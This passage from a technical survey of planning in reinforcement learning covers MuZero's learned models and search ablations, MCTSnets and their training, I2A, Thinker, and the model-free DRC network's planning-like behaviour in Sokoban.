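In 2021, Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. If even one policy is missing from the set, the guarantee can fail, because the missing policy may be the best one and the model may give it too low a value. MuZero falls far short of this condition. Grimm and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that MuZero's strength might come from covering many policies and functions, but their 2021 paper proves that a simplified form of MuZero's loss limits the model's error for a single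 policy, the one that collected the data. Adding a loss for the values of stored past policies slightly improved the median Atari score.

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) seeks a different kind of guarantee by studying MuZero's approach in linear systems with random noise, which are simple enough for proofs. In this approach, a model learns its dynamics only by predicting future costs, values and actions.

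### When the search helps

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance by removing it from different parts of the system. They used eight tasks: Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man with varying mazes, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. In the table, 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

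| Use of the tree search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None (one-step look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

By these medians, about four fifths of the benefit comes from searching during training. The search gives the network better targets to learn from and leads the agent into more instructive situations. Once MuZero was trained, searching before it chose an action made a small difference in most tasks and a large one in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

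Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training and then tested the resulting policy without search. Depth hardly mattered in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can work in Sokoban, even though a bad push may show its effects only many moves later, because the value estimate at each leaf predicts all later rewards. If the value network has learned to recognise a stuck box, the tree does not need to reach the end of the level.

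More search could also lower performance. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the standard 10 to 150. Errors in the model may be responsible, but they cannot be the only limit on the benefit of more search, because larger searches that used the real simulator instead of the model scored only about 2 points higher than the standard agent.

One test replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network makes large errors after moves that the agent would rarely play. Breadth-first search runs into these errors, which MuZero's usual search mostly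 avoids.

Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with the learned model, scores rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

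### Policies unlike the agent's own

Jinke He and colleagues examined MuZero's learned model separately from the rest of the agent. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were accurate one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data. He and colleagues next tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

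This limits what planning can discover. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model cannot reliably identify better policies that differ greatly from the agent's current one.

To see how much planning the model could support, He and colleagues removed the value network and evaluated leaves by simulating random actions from them inside the model. They ran the search both with the learned policy as a guide and with equal probabilities for all actions.

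| Task | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, far worse than with the real rules | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

The test is harsher than MuZero's normal operation because model errors accumulate over long random playouts, which a value network would cut short. The complete agents played substantially better with search than without it in all three tasks, and the benefit was larger than Hamrick and colleagues found in most of their tasks. But part of that benefit may come from the value network, so it does not show that the model is accurate.

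In AlphaZero, the policy saves time by directing the search toward promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate. He et al. confirmed in Cart Pole that simulated paths had smaller errors when the policy guided them. They speculate that MuZero owes its success less to planning with the model than to the model's structure, which may help the network represent values and policies. That seems plausible for their three tasks but fits Go less well, because there MuZero performed about as well as a perfect model even in searches far longer than those in training.

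### Pictures from the abstract states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what the abstract states contain. They trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, a network that turns an abstract state back into a picture of the game. The agents played about as well with the decoder as without it.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurred after 20. The decoded Atari images were worse. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even when the abstract state came directly from the real screen.

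The decoder was part of the training, which pushed the abstract states to hold the information needed to produce the pictures. The clear Go boards therefore show that MuZero's dynamics can track a board when trained to do so, but not that an ordinary MuZero does. A probe fitted to an unmodified agent after training would be better evidence on that point. The missing ball is more informative, because the agent played Breakout reasonably well even though a decoder trained to find the ball could not recover its position from the abstract states.

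Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree from Gomoku. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after one side had won. The decoded pictures of these impossible positions were blurred, but the values remained accurate and still matched the result up to about ten moves after a game had ended. The model had not fully learned the rules about where and when a player may move, but in these cases the search did not need them.

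Guei and colleagues propose that MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model because averaging value estimates corrects many of the errors. For example, if four estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, their average is exactly right. Averaging the values along 15 or 30 imagined moves reduced the error considerably in Go but made no difference in Pong, apparently because most of the errors in Pong were in the same direction. However, these averages followed the moves of recorded games. A real search returns more often to branches that look good, including those that the model overrates, so its errors may cancel less well.

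The effect of longer searches also varied by game. Play in Go and Gomoku kept improving with more simulations, and scores in Pong stayed near perfect. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. These agents used much smaller networks than DeepMind's and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so search may become harmful at a different point in a full-size MuZero.

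## MCTSnets

Guez and colleagues presented MCTSnets in July 2018 at the machine-learning conference ICML, more than a year before MuZero appeared. An MCTSnet keeps the simulations and the growing tree of MCTS but replaces its formulas with trained networks. Its designers supply the exact rules of the game, and training determines how it searches. MuZero instead learns a model of its environment and searches it with hand-written rules.

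Ordinary MCTS stores very little about each simulation, which is one reason to replace the formulas. Suppose a simulation in Sokoban reaches a position where a box is stuck in a corner. MCTS only increases the visit count and updates the average at each node on the path. A richer memory could also record which box got stuck. Guez and colleagues add that programmers usually train the evaluation function separately from the search, so the training doesn't account for how the search will combine the evaluations.

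### Simulations without a tree

An earlier DeepMind system had already learned to interpret simulations. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described an agent called I2A, which chooses each move in three steps:

1. Simulate. For each available action, the agent imagines taking it and then continues for a few steps with a small, fast policy trained to imitate the agent's own choices. A learned model predicts the image and reward after each step.
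2. Summarize. An LSTM reads each imagined sequence from the last step back to the first and condenses it into a vector.
3. Decide. The agent joins these vectors to the output of an ordinary convolutional network that sees only the real position. The final layers turn the result into move probabilities.

With simulations of five steps, I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels with four boxes. A standard model-free network solved less than 60%, and a larger one 70%. Simulations of 15 steps raised I2A's score above 90%. I2A did about as well when Weber and colleagues gave it a worse model, whose predicted images had missing and duplicated objects. A version that replaced the LSTM with a fixed formula, which added up the predicted rewards and a final value, did far worse with the bad model. The LSTM had apparently learned which parts of the simulations to ignore.

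I2A solved 87% of levels using about 1,400 simulated steps per level, while MCTS with a perfect model needed about 25,000 to solve as many. But I2A's simulations are independent. If the first shows that a push blocks a corridor, the second cannot use that information, and no simulation can return to a promising position to try different moves from it. An MCTSnet can do both because it keeps a memory for every position in a tree.

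### The same stages with learned parts

The table compares an MCTSnet with the version of MCTS described at the start.

| Stage | MCTS | MCTSnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory at each node | Visit counts and average results | A vector h of 128 numbers |
| Select | A fixed formula | Simulation policy, π |
| Evaluate a new leaf | Random play or a value network | Embedding network, ε |
| Back up | Average the results | Backup network, β |
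| Choose the real move | The most visited action | Readout network, ρ |

The embedding network is a convolutional network that takes a position s and produces its first memory vector, h(s) = ε(s), which contains 128 numbers. A value network would reduce the position to a single number. The design does not specify what the 128 numbers should represent.

In the simplest version of the simulation policy, a small network reads the memory of the current node and gives a probability for each action. The best version combines two scores:

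ψ(s, a) = w₀ · ψₚ(s, a) + w₁ · u(h(s), h(s′)),

where s′ is the position that action a leads to, and the probability of the action is proportional to exp(ψ(s, a)). The first score, ψₚ, comes from a small model-free network that has learned to predict good moves from the position alone. The second comes from a network u that reads the memories of the position and its successor, so it can change as the search goes on. In MCTS, the visit counts and averages have this role.

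The backup network updates each parent from its child:

h(s) ← h(s) + g(φ) · f(φ), with φ = (h(s), h(s′), r, a).

Here r is the reward for the step, f is a proposed change to the memory, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that scales the change. The running average in MCTS has the same form. In the earlier example, a fourth result of 0.9 changed the average from 0.5 to 0.5 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.6, so the gate is ¼ and the proposed change is 0.4. A backup network could therefore learn to average if the memory also stored the number of visits, but it could also learn to give more weight to the best continuation.

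MCTS passes the result of the latest simulation to every node on the path, while an MCTSnet passes each parent its child's updated memory, which summarizes what the search has found below that child so far.

After the last simulation, the readout network turns the root's memory into probabilities for the real moves. The program still counts visits, but only to recognize when a simulation has reached a new position.

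### Four simulations

Guez and colleagues illustrate the process with a search of four simulations from a position A. The updates below leave out the rewards and actions to save space.

| Simulation | Path | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | h(A) = ε(A) |
| 2 | A → B | h(B) = ε(B), then h(A) ← β(h(A), h(B)) |
| 3 | A → C | h(C) = ε(C), then h(A) ← β(h(A), h(C)) |
| 4 | A → B → D | h(D) = ε(D), then h(B) ← β(h(B), h(D)), then h(A) ← β(h(A), h(B)) |

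The first simulation makes no choices, because the root is still new. In the second, the policy uses h(A) to choose an action that leads to B. By the third, h(A) contains information from B, which may affect the choice to go to C instead. The fourth simulation returns to B, where h(B) has not changed since the second because the third did not pass through B. It then continues to D, and information from D passes back through B to A.

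The order of the simulations matters because each update depends on the memory already in place, whereas an average of the results would be the same in any order. If the search had visited C before B, it could have built the same tree but ended with a different memory at the root.

For a given set of paths, the whole search is one deep network. Its inputs are the positions A, B, C and D, and its output is the readout from h(A). Every update is differentiable, so gradients can flow from the error in the final move back through the backup network to the embedding of each position. These gradients train everything except the choice of paths.

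### Choices that have no derivative

Gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a branch. Mittal and Lee (2024) point out in *Differentiable Tree Search Network* that a tiny change in the weights can produce a different tree and make the loss jump.

Choosing at random, with probabilities set by the network, makes the average loss smooth, so it has a derivative that training can use. Suppose going left leads to a loss of 0.8, going right leads to a loss of 1.4, and the policy goes left with probability 0.6. The average loss is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.04. Raising the probability of going left by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.006, although the loss of a single search still jumps between 0.8 and 1.4.

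The network can't try every path to compute this average, so REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the derivative from the paths that the search samples. After each search, it changes the weights in the direction that makes the sampled choices more likely, in proportion to a reward. In an MCTSnet, the reward is the negative of the final loss. The loss is −log p(a\*), where p(a\*) is the probability that the readout gives to the correct move. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 0.9 to about 41%.

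This estimate is right on average but very noisy. If each of 25 simulations extends a single line of play by one move, the search makes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 choices, and all of them receive the same reward. With a final loss of 0.9, that reward is −0.9, so training makes every choice slightly less likely, including the good ones. Good choices become more likely only over many searches, because searches that contain them tend to end with smaller losses.

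### Credit for each simulation

Guez and colleagues reduce the noise by using the search's ability to stop at any time. The readout network can output a move after every simulation, so each simulation has its own loss. They reward simulation m with the fall in loss it brings, ℓₘ₋₁ − ℓₘ, and define the starting loss ℓ₀ as zero.

Suppose the losses after the four simulations above are 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 0.9. The rewards are then −2.0, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.7. They add up to −0.9, the negative of the final loss, so the scheme only divides the original reward among the simulations. The first reward is large and negative because the scheme starts from a loss of zero, but it affects no choice because the first simulation made none.

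The choices in a simulation can't affect rewards that came before it. Each simulation's choices therefore receive credit only for the rewards from that point on, with later rewards discounted:

Rₘ = (ℓₘ₋₁ − ℓₘ) + γ · (ℓₘ − ℓₘ₊₁) + γ² · (ℓₘ₊₁ − ℓₘ₊₂) + …

This γ discounts over simulations and has nothing to do with the discount on rewards in the game.

| Simulation | Loss afterwards | Reward | Credit, γ = 1 | Credit, γ = 0.5 | Credit, γ = 0 |
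| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 | No choices | No choices | No choices |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With γ = 1, the credit is the loss before the simulation minus the final loss. On average, this gives the same gradient as the undivided reward, with less noise. Discounting reduces the noise further but changes what the network is trained to do. The third simulation in the example went to C and made the prediction slightly worse. Without a discount, it still receives 0.6, mostly for an improvement that the fourth simulation found in another branch. With γ = 0, it receives −0.1, which seems closer to its real contribution. But the second simulation's credit also falls, from 1.1 to 0.5, although it may have been responsible for the full 1.1, because it opened the way to B and the fourth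 simulation could not have reached D without B. Discounting favours simulations that help immediately over those that prepare for later ones.

The complete gradient of the loss, averaged over searches, is

−∇ log p(a\*) − Σ Rₘ · ∇ log π(zₘ),

where zₘ stands for the choices made in simulation m. The first term trains the differentiable parts, and the second trains the simulation policy. Guez and colleagues print a plus sign before the sum in their final formula. With their definition of Rₘ, gradient descent would then discourage helpful simulations, so the sign is probably a misprint. Mittal and Lee use the same scheme with consistent signs. The training loss also includes a term that favours varied choices, to keep the policy from settling on one path too early.

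### Learning from a longer search

An MCTSnet could learn by reinforcement learning, but Guez and colleagues trained theirs on examples of good moves. To produce these, they ran ordinary MCTS with a value network and about 2,000 simulations per move on 250,000 Sokoban levels, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes. This search solved about 92% of the levels, in 60 moves on average, and they stopped the rest after 100 moves. That works out to roughly 16 million labelled positions and more than 30 billion simulations.

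The MCTSnet received each position as four grids that marked the walls, the player, the boxes and the targets. It had to predict the move that the long search had chosen. It was not given the steps of that search, whereas some of the transformers described later learned from written records of searches. The researchers then tested it by having it play new levels.

| Method | Simulations per move | Levels solved |
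| --- | --- | --- |
| MCTS with a value network | 25 | About 30% |
| MCTS with policy and value networks | 25 | About 65% |
| MCTSnet | 25 | 84% |
| The search that produced the labels | About 2,000 | About 92% |

These percentages reflect small differences in the rate of mistakes. If each failure came from a single fatal move and a level took 60 moves, the MCTSnet would make such a move about once every 340 moves, the stronger MCTS baseline once every 140 and the weaker one once every 50.

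MCTS with only a value network needed about 500 simulations per move, 20 times as many as the MCTSnet, to match its performance. The MCTSnet wasn't necessarily 20 times as fast, because each of its simulations also runs small networks at every node on the path. The 65% baseline is a fairer comparison, since the MCTSnet's simulation policy includes a network that predicts good moves. The MCTSnet still had an advantage in that comparison, because training had adjusted all its parts to work with exactly 25 simulations.

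### Whether the simulated positions matter

A network trained on 16 million good moves might play well without any search, so Guez and colleagues tested theirs with a sham simulator that returned the same position after every action and always gave a reward of 0. The network could still carry out the steps of a search, but it never saw a future position. They ran one sham version with two simulations, enough to use every component, and another with 25 to match the full network's computation. The network with the real simulator solved more levels than either. Weber and colleagues had found a similar result for I2A with the same kind of control.

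This is good evidence that the MCTSnet uses the positions it visits. Sokoban has no randomness, so the present position already implies everything about the positions that can follow, but visiting those positions can make that information much easier to detect. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, gives the example of a chess program that misjudges the current position but whose look-ahead reaches positions that are clearly won or lost. Similarly, a Sokoban network may fail to predict that a box will get stuck but recognize a stuck box in a position it visits.

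The control does not test whether the tree itself helps, because future positions might help just as much if the network received them in some other arrangement, as in I2A. I2A's best-known score of 87% is close to the MCTSnet's 84%, and the two used a similar amount of simulation. A search of 25 simulations adds 24 positions to the root, or 1,440 over a level of 60 moves, while I2A simulated about 1,400 steps per level. But I2A learned by reinforcement from about a billion steps of play and used images and a learned model. The MCTSnet had labelled moves, about a tenth as many steps, a symbolic map and the exact rules. Because of these differences, the scores do not show whether the tree was an improvement. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), discussed in the next section, compares several architectures on Sokoban more directly.

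### Where the improvement comes from

Guez and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the paths, all with 25 simulations:

- Random. The simulations choose actions uniformly at random. The network still performed reasonably well, because it had learned how to evaluate the positions, combine the results and choose a move.
- Learned, simple version. A small network chooses from the node's memory, and plain REINFORCE trains it. This did better than random choice.
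- Distilled. The simulations follow only the model-free network that predicts good moves (w₁ = 0 in the formula above). This also worked well.
- Learned, full version. The policy combines the model-free predictions with the memories and trains with the new credit scheme. This gave the best results.

The distilled policy gives the same probabilities at a position in every simulation, whatever the search has found, so it's the best baseline for judging whether the network has learned to direct its search in response to results. The full version did better, which suggests that it has. But the network also played well with the distilled policy, so much of its success doesn't depend on this ability.

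Networks trained with a discount γ below 1 also did better than those with γ = 1, even though only γ = 1 targets the true loss. The advantage shrank late in training but did not disappear. This suggests that the noise in the credit was a bigger problem than the preference for quick improvements.

Mittal and Lee found a similar pattern in a different design, the Differentiable Tree Search Network. Their network repeatedly chooses one node of a tree and expands all its actions, and finally passes the highest values back to the root. In a simple test, it solved 99.3% of navigation tasks. It solved 98.5% without dividing credit among the search steps, and 97.7% without any REINFORCE training. Learning where to search improved the results of both designs, but most of their performance did not depend on it. But the navigation task left little room for improvement, so it may understate the benefit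 for harder problems.

The gate in the backup network was more important for training. Without it, the network consistently did worse with 10 simulations. With more than 25, training became numerically unstable, because the search applies the same network repeatedly and small errors can grow. Guez and colleagues observed that the gated network quickly learned to suppress the updates from the tree and then let them in gradually. It therefore chose moves mostly from the root position early in training and came to rely on the search later.

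Networks with more simulations generally reached better results with less training. Each network used the same number of simulations in training and testing, so the experiment shows that a larger search helps a network learn, but not whether a trained MCTSnet improves when it gets extra time on a hard position. Ordinary MCTS generally does improve with time. An MCTSnet can also run for longer, since the same networks work for any number of simulations, but the learned updates may not remain useful beyond the number used in training.

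### An improved search or a discovered one

MCTSnet started with much of what a search needs to work. It had a perfect simulator, so every position it imagined was possible. Each simulation started at the root, added one position and sent information back along the same path. The correct moves used in training came from a search with 80 times as many simulations. Training improved how the program stored, combined and used the results of a small search, but the strategy of trying several continuations was built in.

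The search that the network learns to imitate solves more levels, but the network is faster. The 30 billion simulations are needed only once, and each later move takes 25. Guez and colleagues suggest that the method could also work without a fixed teacher. An MCTSnet could learn from the results of its own longer searches, improve, and then produce better examples, much as AlphaZero did. They did not test this, so it is unclear whether an MCTSnet could start learning Sokoban without good examples.

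They also suggest replacing the simulator with a learned model, so that the search could learn to allow for the model's errors. Mittal and Lee provide some evidence for this. They trained their network on 1,000 recorded journeys in which a robot left a hall with two exits, then tested it in halls with one exit. For comparison, they trained the same components separately and combined them only for the test.

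| Nodes expanded in the test | Model and search trained together | Trained separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 80.4% |

Both versions trained with the equivalent of 10 expansions or fewer. Longer searches made the separately trained version worse, as one would expect if they ran into more of the model's errors, but did not harm the jointly trained one. The jointly trained model was also trained to predict the next internal state and reward. Without these targets, its success rate with 10 expansions fell to 91.1%, so training on the final decision alone did not produce the best model.

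*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) left more of the search to be learned. Its agent has a learned model and takes 19 imagined steps before each real move. At each imagined step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to continue from the resulting position or return to the root. The program forces a return after five steps away from the root. The agent is given no examples of how to search and no reward for imagined steps, so it learns to use them through reinforcement learning on the reward from the real game.

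After 50 million frames of Sokoban, the agent solved 95% of levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without the imagined steps. It also searched differently from MCTS. An MCTS simulation returns to the root when it reaches a new position, whereas this agent learned to return after a move that could not be undone. It chose its real moves using both visit counts and predicted returns, while standard MCTS uses only visit counts.

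The program still helped the agent by giving it, at each step, the visit count for each action and the average and highest returns found so far, which are much the same statistics that MCTS keeps. Chung and colleagues found that the agent could do without these summaries if it had a recurrent memory of its own, but it failed to learn to plan without either. Even with the memory, it failed when they removed both the summaries and the learned policy and value estimates that indicated which positions were promising. An agent can therefore learn when to explore, when to give up on a line and how to use the results, but in these experiments it did so only with a memory of earlier simulations and some initial guidance on where to look.

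## A network that plans without planning structure

In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network that solved 99% of new Sokoban levels without a search tree, a simulator or layers that imitate value iteration. Three of them, Arthur Guez, Théophane Weber and David Silver, had worked on MCTSnets the year before. Guez, Mirza and colleagues describe the network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They trained it with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, then tested whether it behaved like a planner.

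### A memory for every square

The DRC is built from convolutional LSTMs, or ConvLSTMs. Like the GPPN, a ConvLSTM has a small memory for every square of the board and updates all of them with the same local rule. In Sokoban, each memory holds 32 numbers. A layer updates each number c and then computes an output h:

c ← f · c + i · u, then h = o · tanh(c).

The usual LSTM gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, set how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it outputs. The new content u lies between −1 and 1. The layer computes all four with 3×3 convolutions over the encoded picture of the board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. If the old memory c is 0.6, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94.

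A DRC(D, N) stacks D of these layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times before every move. With N = 3, its state after seeing picture xₜ is

sₜ = F(F(F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ),

where F is one run through the stack. The state carries over from one move to the next. The version that worked best across tasks, DRC(3,3), makes nine layer updates per move, so over a level of 30 moves its memory passes through 270 of them.

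Each update carries information one square further, so nine updates are enough to cross the board. A faster route sends the average and maximum of each channel to every square, and another connection feeds the top layer's output back to the bottom layer for the next run. Removing these extras slowed learning or slightly lowered the score, but none was essential. A small fully connected network then turns the result into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

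The agent received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for each step. It was not trained to predict the next board.

The design still has a bias that suits Sokoban, because its memories are arranged in a grid and updated locally, much as each push in the game affects neighbouring squares. When the researchers replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, which have no spatial layout, the success rate fell to 74%. The DRC lacks planning structure only in the sense that its designers did not copy any part of it from a planning algorithm.

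### Against the networks built to plan

Guez, Mirza and colleagues compared the DRC with several earlier designs on Sokoban and on 32×32 grids with obstacles. The ResNet in the table is a very deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers. The percentages show the share of levels solved after a given number of training steps.

| Network | Grid, 1 million steps | Grid, 10 million | Sokoban, 20 million | Sokoban, 1 billion | Weights (Sokoban version) |
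| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% | 80% | 99% | 2.0 million |
| ResNet | – | – | 14% | 96% | 52.6 million |
| Conventional convolutional network | 3% | 90% | 25% | 92% | 2.1 million |
| I2A | – | – | 21% | 84% | 7.8 million |
| Ordinary LSTM | – | – | 5% | 74% | 2.2 million |
| ATreeC | – | – | 1% | 57% | 3.3 million |
| VIN | 80% | 97% | 12% | 56% | 0.06 million |

On the grids, the VIN was far ahead after a million steps, but the DRC had overtaken it by ten million. Here the VIN's inductive bias did help most when training experience was scarce.

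The VIN never had such a lead on Sokoban. A VIN needs the agent's cell as input, but here it received only a picture, so the researchers gave it the DRC's encoder and replaced its attention step with a learned mask that combines Q-values from across the board. They also tried a second update rule and 102 combinations of settings. The VIN still fits Sokoban poorly because its planning MDP has only one state per square. Its value map can represent where the keeper should stand, but it has no state for a board on which a box has moved. The conventional network, which has no planning structure, did much better. The VIN also had less than a thirtieth as many weights as any other network in the table, so its size may explain part of the gap.

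The other planning networks also differed somewhat from their original versions. ATreeC searched only two or three moves deep and had no extra training targets for its internal model. I2A had scored 90% in its original tests, with a model trained in advance and unlimited new levels. In this comparison, it learned the model during training and was tested on levels that were not in the training set.

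MCTSnet's score of 84% does not belong in the table, because MCTSnet learned to imitate a long search and had a symbolic map and the exact rules. The DRC learned from pictures and rewards and had no simulator, but it trained on about ten times as many steps. The DRC is better compared with the search that MCTSnet imitated. That search solved about 92% of levels from the same kind of generator with a limit of 100 moves, while the DRC solved 99% with a limit of 120 moves and no simulations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that DRC agents also outperform MuZero in Sokoban.

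However, a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning. To find harder levels, Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs once per move, and erased its memory before every move. It still solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. Most of these levels evidently don't require long deliberation, so the difference between 95% and 99% is more informative than the 99% score.

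### Thinking across moves

The researchers also varied the number of layers and how many times the layers ran per move, keeping the total at nine layer updates. A network with nine layers run once learned more slowly at first than one with three layers run three times, but their final performance was similar. On harder levels, the nine-layer network did better, scoring 94% against 91.5%. A network with one layer run nine times did worse than both. Repeating the same layers within a move is therefore not essential to the DRC's success.

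Carrying memory from one move to the next seems to matter more. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained similar Sokoban agents with and without this memory that used about the same computation per move. On the smallest computing budget, agents with memory did best with four layers, while those without it did best with eight and scored much lower. On the largest budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, while those with memory had levelled off by four.

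A plausible reason is that many moves in Sokoban are easy. While the keeper walks down a corridor towards a box, the network can keep working out where to push it, which is harder. A network without memory has to solve the whole level again at every step. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the related result that policies can improve significantly by using more computation with the same number of weights.

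### Tests of planning-like behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues chose to judge planning by a network's behavior. They reasoned that a network that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra computing time.

To test how well the networks learn from little data, the researchers trained them on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. DRC(3,3) has only about 17% more weights than DRC(1,1) but does about three times as much computation per move, and the extra computation seems to have helped it find a method that works on new levels. The researchers saw a similar difference when they trained both networks to imitate an expert, so it does not depend on how the agents explored.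 But the experiment limited only the variety of levels, and the agents could play each one many times. Learning from few levels is a weaker kind of data efficiency than learning from little experience.

The researchers next tested the networks, which had trained on levels with four boxes, on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. I2A, which had a model and simulated ahead, had lost 34 points in its designers' version of the test. Memorized responses to familiar arrangements would be of little use on these levels. But good local rules for pushing boxes might carry over, so the networks could have achieved this result without planning the whole level.

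In the last test, the researchers added up to ten "thinking steps" at the start of a level, forcing trained networks to take actions that had no effect. The picture stayed the same during these steps, but the network's memory continued to change. DRC networks then solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium-difficulty levels, while an ordinary LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7 points with six thinking steps, though performance dropped slightly beyond 16.

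Because the weights and the picture stay the same, the gain must come from further computation. This is the best of the behavioural evidence, but it does not identify the computation. The network could be searching through more candidate plans, repeatedly improving a single rough plan, or spreading information across the board without representing a plan at all. Its memory also starts out blank, so it may just need a few steps to process a complicated level. Bush and colleagues point out more generally that mechanisms other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour in the environments tested. Their own evidence that the DRC does plan comes from inside the network.

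### Where explicit search still wins

The hardest Sokoban set has 3,332 levels. The researchers chose levels that a trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts, so the set is biased against networks of this kind. Their DRC(9,1) solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

The method was Levin tree search, which uses a policy to decide which positions to examine first. It calculates d/π for each position, where d is the number of moves from the start and π is the probability that the policy would make all those moves, and examines positions with lower values first. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) gives a guarantee that the search reaches a solution after expanding at most 1 + d/π positions.

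Suppose a solution takes 40 moves and the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9. Then π is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, and the search needs at most about 2,700 expansions. If the probability is 0.8, the limit rises to about 300,000. A policy that makes occasional mistakes can still guide a search very well, because the search can back up and try other moves, while an agent that follows the policy directly cannot undo a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

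Orseau and colleagues later solved all 3,332 levels without a neural network. To guide the search, they used tables that give move probabilities for small patterns of squares around the player, and multiplied the probabilities from all the matching patterns. They trained the tables on 50,000 levels, and the search took an average of 3.3 seconds and about 48,000 expansions per level. Explicit search has a clear advantage here when the rules are available. The DRC has no simulator in which to try moves, so the comparison does not show that it plans badly with the information it has.

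### Must a planner have a model?

Whether the DRC plans depends partly on how planning is defined. In the tradition of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, planning requires a model of the environment. In one version of this definition, from *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020), a planning method can set its model to any state and try different actions from there, whereas a learner without a model has to continue from whatever state its action leads to. By this standard the DRC does not plan, because nobody gave it a model or a procedure for using one.

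Such a definition is easy to apply, but it classifies a system by the parts its designers provided. It doesn't account for the possibility that training might produce something that works like a model inside the DRC's memory. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) defines planning as interaction with a simulator or world model, but it puts the DRC in a separate category of "implicit planning" agents, between explicit planners such as MuZero and agents that don't plan.

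Guez, Mirza and colleagues defend their behavioural definition with a thought experiment. They ask whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly in a difficult domain, just because it does not look ahead explicitly. The example is persuasive if the network would match the planner in every situation. But researchers can check the match only in the situations they test, and a network could match a planner in all of those by some other means. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that Guez, Mirza and colleagues never defined precisely what it means for the DRC to plan internally.

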